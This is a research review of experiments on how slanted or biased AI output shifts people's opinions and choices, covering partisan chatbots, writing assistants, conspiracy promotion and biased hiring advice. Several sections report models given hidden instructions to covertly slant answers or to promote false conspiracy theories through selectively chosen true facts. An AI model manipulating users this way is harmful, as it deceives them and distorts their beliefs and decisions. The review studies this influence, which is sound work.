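Slanted answers shift people's beliefs, at least for the few minutes that most experiments cover. The shift tends to be small when the slant is a model's default, but it can be large when hidden instructions tell the model to argue for one side. Most experiments use these instructions, and few test what happens when somebody asks an ordinary question.

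### Two little-known events in American history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested default slant directly in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded university courses on the history and culture of people of colour. Each participant got either text from Wikipedia or a default, liberal or conservative summary by GPT-4o. For the default summaries, the researchers asked the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative ones, they gave it political opinions to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate.

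Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

A difference of 0.14 standard deviations means that the average reader of the default summaries ended up more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

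The liberal and conservative summaries came from the same model and covered the same events, so the 0.31-point gap between their readers must come mostly from the framing. The result for the default summaries is less certain. The 0.10-point shift counts as transmission only if Wikipedia's account is fair, and the texts may also have differed in clarity or detail. When Shu and colleagues split the readers by ideology, they found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives. A small effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in any of the three, which is hard to reconcile with an effect overall.

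The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that instructions to write conservatively may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced weaker texts. They also found that GPT-4o framed a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots, but they tested summaries of only two events on readers.

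### Summaries of product reviews

An experiment with shoppers seems to show a much larger effect. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or chatbot summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews.

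However, the researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of a review, for example from negative to positive. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that between 1.4% and 2.2% of summaries across four models turned a negative review into a positive one. If 2% of summaries raise the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points and the rest have no effect, the average effect is about 0.6 percentage points.

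The rest do have some effect, but much of it cancels out. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative, and two of the other models were almost as evenly balanced, so these three showed little overall bias. The fourth, the small Phi-3-mini, made reviews more negative about twice as often as it made them more positive. The most common change in every model was from positive to neutral. A shopper who reads one of the drastic summaries may still buy the wrong headset, but the experiment doesn't show that summaries make people in general buy more. The participants also only said what they would buy and spent no money.

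### When is a shift learning?

Fair answers can change people's minds too, so a change of mind isn't harmful in itself. To separate learning from the effect of bias, researchers need to compare slanted answers with a fair source of information.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this comparison. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then give their views again. People on opposite sides of an issue can accept this procedure as fair without agreeing on what the outcome should be.

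The researchers took the results for 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the others talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. After talking for about ten minutes, people's answers to questions about US politics had moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts movement in both directions, and people's answers vary a little even when their views haven't changed.

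Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable, though they warn against treating the polls as a perfect standard. People choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and a chatbot that moves opinion the other way might sometimes give better information than those materials do.

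Another problem is that a correlation can be high even when a model is biased. Suppose deliberation changes support for three spending proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a chatbot changes it by 0, +1 and +2. The correlation is perfect, but the chatbot's effect is one point higher for every proposal. The briefing materials and the models could also share a slant, which would make their effects look alike. The result is some evidence that people learned from the chatbots, but it doesn't rule out that a default slant also moved them.

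The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have agreed with users more than political opponents would have. The six models had similar effects on people's views, so a user who had picked a different one would probably have ended up with similar views.

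*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A slanted answer fits neither description well, because the reader can inspect the reasons it gives but not the ones it leaves out.

### Chatbots told to favour a party

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each of them a chatbot based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants gave their opinions on two obscure policies, asked the chatbot about them, and then gave their opinions again. The policies included covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and tends to be supported by conservatives, and the Lacey Act, an American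 wildlife law from 1900 that liberals tend to support. About four in five participants began by asking what the policy was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

Some people moved away from their own party's position. On the policies that conservatives support, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7 compared with the neutral one, while the liberal chatbot moved Republicans in the liberal direction. On the policies that liberals support, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four in both parties. The results were the same among people who knew nothing about the policies beforehand.

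Other combinations had no detectable effect. The conservative chatbot didn't make Republicans significantly more favourable to conservative policies, perhaps because they already supported them. The liberal chatbot didn't raise support for liberal policies in either party. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbot had already moved people in the liberal direction, which left little room for the liberal one to move them further. That makes the results harder to interpret, because the neutral chatbot was the reference point. It may have moved people by teaching them something or through a default slant, and the experiment can't show which.

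In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a city's remaining funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They sent a first draft to the chatbot for comments and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The researchers compared each slanted chatbot with the neutral one for each party and area of spending, and 12 of the 16 differences were significant.

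The slanted chatbots worked mainly through framing. They used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but stressed different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents.

### Does it help to notice the slant?

Only 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was biased. They had four options, two meaning yes and two meaning no, so random answers would have given 50%. The slant shifted the views of people who noticed it about as much as the views of people who didn't.

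This doesn't rule out that noticing protects people, because the researchers didn't control who noticed. Suppose a heavily slanted conversation moves people 10 points, a mildly slanted one moves them 5, and noticing the slant halves its effect. People are more likely to notice a heavy slant. If everyone with a heavily slanted conversation notices and nobody else does, both groups move 5 points, and noticing appears to make no difference. The comparison could also overstate the protection, since people who were hard to move for other reasons, such as firm opinions, may have been quicker to call the chatbot biased. Only about 100 people noticed, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

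The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people is also weak. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced in one case, when Democrats discussed policies that conservatives support. Two of the budget results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. Participants rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may have differed from the others in education or confidence. Fisher and colleagues call this result a hypothesis for further research, although they also recommend teaching people about AI.

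A better test is to tell some participants about the slant and compare them with others who don't know. Researchers at Cornell University have done this with a writing assistant.

### Slant in writing suggestions

The Cornell work began with an experiment on GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences without help from the model, so they were not simply accepting everything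 it suggested. Most did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes two newer experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. In the second, they wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The AI assistant leaned liberal on two of those topics and conservative on the other two. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side on every topic. Telling them before or after they wrote that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift.

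This is better evidence about awareness than Fisher and colleagues' comparison, because the researchers controlled who received a warning. But it may not apply to someone who only reads an answer. In the experiment on school tests, a third group read a list of arguments the AI had generated in advance, and their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the suggestions while writing. Williams-Ceci explains this by saying that people who write in support of a position tend to come to believe it. That could still happen to a warned writer who accepts a suggestion, whereas a warned reader can discount the paragraph.

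### Conspiracy theories and true but misleading facts

In most of these experiments, the model favoured a side that nobody could call wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can also move people towards a false belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An automated fact-check classified 91% of these theories as false. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The table gives the average change in points.

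| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage. In the two experiments in which GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it raised belief in a theory when promoting it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Participants also thought the chatbot that promoted the theory was no more biased than the one that argued against it. The main exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which usually argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

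The instruction to be accurate reduced the increase in belief by almost two thirds. One reason is that the chatbot failed to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. In those conversations, it often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Even when it did promote the theory, the effect was only 64% as large as with the standard model. The instruction did not make the chatbot significantly less effective at arguing against theories.

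The remaining 64% matters a great deal for slant because, with the instruction, the chatbot persuaded people mostly with true statements. The fact-check rated only 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories as clearly false. Even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. The chatbot could stress suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the participant draw the wrong conclusion.

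A correction more than reversed the effect. After Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation with a chatbot, which told them that the AI had misled them and rebutted the false claims they had heard. Their belief immediately fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

That is true compared with the starting point, but people who heard only the case against a theory ended up 12.1 points below their own starting point. Those who were misled and then corrected finished about 6 points higher than those who were never misled, and about 10 points higher in the second experiment. The two kinds of conversation had different content, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the false claims, but it is a reason not to assume that a correction removes all their influence. The researchers also measured belief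 immediately after the correction. Outside an experiment, somebody would have to know that the user had been misled before they could correct them.

The fourth experiment tested whether the new beliefs affected what people were willing to say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, the share rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant, although belief had risen by more than 20 points. The posts were only for the experiment, but the result suggests that a large shift in belief can produce a much smaller change in behaviour.

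### Eight weeks of covert slant

Chatbots have become very effective at persuasion when instructed to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems persuaded people more reliably than championship debaters did, and raised almost three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers. The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can supply. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

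Still, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of this power outside experiments. The effect could exist undetected, but a long field experiment gives a more specific reason to doubt it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the first group, hidden instructions made the chatbot argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their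 view.

The covert slant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert slant's effect corresponds to a 1 percentage point change in support, and the open conversation's to 21 points. The 1-point estimate has a range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question may be zero.

How participants used the chatbot explains part of the tenfold gap. In 40% of cases, the slanted chatbot never mentioned basic income to the person using it. This happened even though the researchers chose the topic because it fits easily into conversations about money and work, and added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. Counting only those who received the slanted message would roughly double the effect, to 0.068, still only about a fifth of the effect of the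 open conversation.

The messages were also shorter. A typical slanted conversation had about 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may have mattered too, because the researchers measured opinions right after the open conversation but often days or weeks after the covert message. Among people who had raised a suitable topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. Those people may have differed from the others, but the estimate suggests that some of the effect had worn off before the researchers measured it.

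Participants were slightly more likely to call the slanted chatbot biased than the ordinary one, and slightly less willing to recommend it. They rated the open conversation as far more biased, by 1.28 standard deviations, but it was also the one that changed their minds. People can evidently recognise that an argument is one-sided and still find it convincing.

### Do small effects add up?

People who worry about default slant often argue that a small effect repeated many times becomes a large one. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell, the senior author on the historical summaries experiment, says that its effects are modest but "could compound" if somebody often uses chatbots for factual information.

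For that to happen, an effect has to last until the next slanted answer, and the next answer has to add to it. There is some evidence that effects last. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but it found no sign that AI could make them more confident.

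If each slanted answer has the same effect as the first and a fixed share of the effect survives until the next one, the total levels off at

long-run effect = effect of one answer / (1 − share that survives until the next answer)

In the social media test, 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, which means about 84% remained each week if it faded at a steady rate. At that rate, the effect on a person who received one slanted answer a week would eventually be about six times that of a single answer. The 0.10-point shift from the default historical summaries would grow to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, enough to move an average reader from just below the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal" to "somewhat liberal".

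The real total is probably much lower, because later answers are unlikely to have as much effect as the first. A reader learns less from the tenth summary that stresses the workers' grievances than from the first. In the field experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the topic (the top third) received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the top third were no more persuaded.

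These results are good evidence that occasional remarks about a policy don't add up to a large shift in opinion. They are weaker evidence about someone who asks about the same contested subject every week. The slanted chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, when the person had asked about something else. Someone who relies on a slanted chatbot to follow a foreign conflict gets a full slanted answer every time they ask. To test that case, researchers would have to give some people slanted answers and others balanced answers about one subject for months, with dozens of answers per person.

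Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the one in the field experiment could matter in a close election, even if it doesn't grow. But they also say that few people raise politics with a chatbot, citing Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Most of these researchers chose topics on which people's views were likely to be easy to change. Fisher and colleagues used obscure policies, and Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. The results may therefore be a fair guide to what happens when people ask about unfamiliar topics, but they may overstate the effect on views about abortion or immigration.

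The evidence for such a difference is mixed, though. In the field experiment, the covert slant had about the same effect on people with strong initial views as on those with weak ones, but the effect was so small that a difference would have been hard to see. The open conversation may have had less effect on people with strong views, but this depended on the method of analysis. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, people changed their spending on schools and public safety, which are familiar subjects, but they had little reason to defend their first draft because the city was imaginary.

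People can also be familiar with a subject without having a firm opinion about it. Among the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots changed participants' beliefs most about one of the best known, the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an "inside job". The participants had heard of it but had not made up their minds.

None of the experiments compared people who could check an answer with people who could not. The participants were nearly all Americans reading in English, often about their own country, and most could have looked up the subject afterwards.

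### Which results rest on old models?

The first writing experiment used GPT-3, and the budget experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo. The historical summaries and three of the four conspiracy experiments used GPT-4o. The models that summarised product reviews were also old or small. Velez and colleagues used much newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

When models are instructed to slant their answers, the older estimates of how much they change beliefs are more likely to be too low than too high. The three newer models that followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories raised belief in them by more than GPT-4o had. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.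 Earlier research had found that models were no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods.

A newer model may write more persuasively but have less default slant to pass on, or a slant in another direction. *DeliberationBench* used conversations with models from 2025, but it compared patterns of opinion change and didn't measure how much of the change was due to slant. The only direct comparison between a model's default account and a reference text is still the one with GPT-4o and two events from American history.

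## Do people adopt a model's prejudices about other people?

People often follow biased advice about others, even when they judge fairly without it. There is much less evidence that they adopt the prejudice themselves. Most of the experiments predate today's models, and several used a simulation or an image classifier as the adviser, not a language model.

### Choosing candidates for a job

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), all about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the right experience, and the researchers dropped any scenario in which a participant picked him. Every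 remaining choice therefore included two men from one group and one from the other.

Participants first chose without advice. They then saw three sets of AI recommendations, one favouring neither group, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves, but based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had preferred white candidates when ranking résumés. They reversed the direction of this bias for some participants. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

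The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often people did, in percent.

| Recommendations | Advice, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | Advice, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| No bias | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
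| Severe, for white candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

Without advice, people showed no significant preference for either group, so most of the bias in their later choices must have come from the recommendations. They followed a moderate bias almost exactly and a severe one 85% to 91% of the time. The results are firmest for severe bias. For moderate bias, three of the eight comparisons with either no advice or unbiased advice were not statistically significant.

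The design probably made people easier to influence than they would be in a real hiring decision. The four qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable, and participants had to favour one group, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. An employer who saw a clear difference between applicants might pay less attention to the advice. On the other hand, participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of all scenarios, although the AI never recommended him, which suggests that some of them read the résumés hastily, as busy recruiters may also do.

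*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) quotes lead author Kyra Wilson as saying that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". The experiment only weakly supports that exception. Participants followed even the severe bias most of the time, and each saw it in only one scenario, where two recommendations for white men may not have looked like a pattern.

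A low opinion of the advice did not reliably protect people from its bias either. For high-status jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor still became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions afterwards, so some may have called the advice unimportant because they had not followed it.

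### Police or medical help?

The wording of biased advice can determine whether people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise, all recruited in 2021. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in a mental health emergency, and chose for each one whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

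The advice came from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After further training on 2,000 short example sentences, it recommended calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Some participants saw advice worded as an instruction, such as "you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and nothing otherwise.

Without advice, people were no more likely to call the police on African American men than on white men, or on Muslim men than on men whose religion the summary did not mention. When clinicians received biased instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African American men and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men. For the other participants who received these instructions, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would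 mean that they called the police on about 40% of African American men in the same situation.

Biased flags produced no significant difference by race or religion in either group. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough room to use their own judgement, but their results also suggest a less encouraging explanation, that people mostly ignored the flags. The biased model's instructions to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while its flags had no detectable effect. Among people without medical expertise, even the unbiased model's flags had no significant effect, so they avoided the harm of bad advice but also missed any benefit of good advice. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, which multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.57.

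The summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants more guarded. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have shown prejudices they already had if the summaries had used a name or an accent instead.

### Essays written with a biased chatbot

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment in which 123 university students wrote a career plan for a fictitious undergraduate described in a biography. Each biography had two versions that differed only in name and pronouns. About a third of the students wrote alone, a third used Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions, and a third used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. Students with the chatbot sent it at least three messages and wrote the final text themselves.

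The researchers used a classifier to find sentences that described the person as independent or ambitious rather than warm or cooperative. They subtracted the average share of such sentences in essays about women from the share in essays about men. The gap was 0.117 for students who wrote alone, 0.032 with the neutral chatbot and 0.242 with the biased one. Almost all the change came from essays about women, which contained fewer descriptions of ambition. Students who used the biased chatbot also recommended an occupation dominated by the person's own gender in 71% of their essays, significantly more often than either of the other groups.

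When the model wrote essays by itself, the gap was 0.343 with the biased instructions and 0.019 with the neutral ones, a difference of 0.324. The difference between the two groups of students was 0.210, so as a rough estimate, 65% of the bias that the instructions added reappeared in the students' essays.

The neutral chatbot may even have reduced stereotyping, since students who wrote alone had a larger gap. But each group had only about 20 essays per gender, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues, in which neither a German writing assistant nor the students who used it showed a significant gender bias. Both results fit the idea that a model's effect on users depends on how biased the model is. Hossain and colleagues instructed their model to be biased, so their result may not apply to the bias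 a model shows by default. Some students may also have accepted the model's wording without agreeing with it.

### Errors that continue without the adviser

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people only copy an AI's errors or keep making them after the AI is gone. They used pictures of invented tissue samples with dark and light cells. Participants learned that a patient had a disease if most of the cells were a certain colour, and had to show in practice trials that they could apply this rule. They then classified 60 samples, and some participants saw labels from a simulated AI as they did so. The AI was right about 50 samples but always wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

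In two of the experiments, participants then classified more samples without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, later repeated the test with the proportions of dark and light cells reversed. The table shows error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. For people who had used the AI, the 2026 figures cover only those who were not warned about its errors.

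| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was off | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In every case, people who had used the AI kept making its mistake at least three times as often as people who had not. Errors on other kinds of sample stayed low, so the AI had not simply made people careless.

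Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have needed time to start looking carefully again. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells help to separate these explanations, because the original rule gave no answer for them and the AI had never labelled any. In the second experiment, former AI users classified an average of 2.91 of five such samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.15 for participants who had not used the AI. In the third, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. A delay in looking carefully wouldn't by itself push these answers in the AI's direction, so at least some participants had probably learned a rule.

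The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but the unassisted phase came immediately after the assisted one. In the 2026 paper, the experiments with recorded lengths lasted about 15 minutes each. They show that a learned error can outlast the advice by minutes, but not whether it lasts into the following week.

### How a small human bias can grow

A model can also learn a bias from people, exaggerate it and pass it on to others. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether they were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

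The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train an image classifier, which then answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, mainly because people's answers were inconsistent. A program that can't predict which of two answers is coming does best by always choosing the more common one. When the researchers trained the classifier on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. When they trained it on accurate answers and changed just enough of them to produce the same 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

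Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. They gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Before using the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's, so they were not copying it case by case. They had become more biased than the people whose answers trained the classifier.

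Other groups received answers from people who had learned the task by watching earlier participants. Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels, so that some participants believed the classifier's answers came from a person, and others believed a person's answers came from the classifier.

| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
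|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answers. When they disagreed with an adviser labelled as an AI, they switched about a third of the time, even when the answers came from people. The bias they learned depended on the actual source as well as the label, partly because the human advisers, who answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, were less biased than the classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would learn less bias from a human who was as biased and consistent as the classifier.

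Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment covers only one round of it. They didn't train a second classifier on the more biased answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. The original participants' bias fell with practice, from 6.7 points in the first block of trials to an average of 1.9 points in the rest.

The effect was smaller when participants judged quantities. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, alongside a programmed adviser whose answers were about 25 percentage points too high. Their estimates rose by about 2 points, or 8% of the adviser's bias. An accurate adviser made people more accurate than they had been at the start, by a similar amount. Participants believed the accurate adviser had influenced them more, although the measured influence was equal.

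### Did expertise protect anyone?

None of these experiments found that expertise protected people from biased advice. In the study of emergency calls, biased instructions swayed clinicians about as much as other participants, and in the résumé experiment, hiring experience made no significant difference. Neither study is a strict test of expertise. Adam and colleagues note that the choice between police and medical help is not strictly medical, and few participants in the résumé experiment were likely to be professional recruiters.

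Being able to do the task alone didn't protect people either. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment from 2023, half the participants classified 40 samples by themselves before using the AI. Their error rate on the critical samples then rose from 7% to 37%, the same rate as people who used the AI from the start.

In that experiment, 81% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. But a person can notice a few mistakes without realising that they all concern the same kind of case. Knowing about the pattern may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on hiring recommendations when they noticed that the advice was biased for or against immigrants.

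There is also slight evidence that professionals can absorb a model's habits at work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians began to decide differently after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. Since this was a case study, other changes at the hospital could also have contributed.

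### A copied judgement or a new attitude?

The experiments on hiring and emergency calls measured choices that people made while they could see the advice. A participant could follow a recommendation to interview two white men without thinking any less of the other candidates. The hiring experiment can't show whether the bias outlasted the advice, because participants always chose without AI before they chose with it. Adding another choice without AI at the end would test this.

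Wilson and colleagues measured attitudes with an implicit association test, which records how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. The scores did not help predict whom people chose. Taking the test before choosing seemed to make choices less stereotyped, by about 13 percentage points for some groups and jobs, but no single comparison was statistically significant. These results suggest that people followed the advice whether or not it matched their own associations.

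In the tissue and face experiments, people learned something beyond copying, but it was a rule about coloured cells or a tendency to see sadness, not a prejudice about a social group. An experiment with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, comes closer to testing whether people adopt such a prejudice. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six real faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share hardly changed (28.4% before and 27.3% after).

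Participants judged new faces differently, even though they had received no advice about those faces. But they were asked who was likely to hold the job, not who would be good at it. Someone who took the pictures as evidence about real managers might change their answer without liking or respecting anyone less. The researchers also measured the change immediately, and they say further work must establish how long it lasts.

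In an earlier study, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, participants saw an AI's biased estimates of other people's emotions, and their impressions of those people became more positive or negative to match. An impression is closer to an attitude than a hiring choice is, but these impressions were of the people the AI had described, not of everyone in their group.

### From recommendations to chatbot answers

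The hiring results apply most directly to an employer who pastes several résumés into a chatbot and asks whom to interview. Like the participants, the employer receives a judgment of each person. That judgment can be biased, since today's models still rate the same content as less professional when it is written in African American English. A conversation could strengthen the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot would also give reasons, or weaken it, because the employer could question those reasons.

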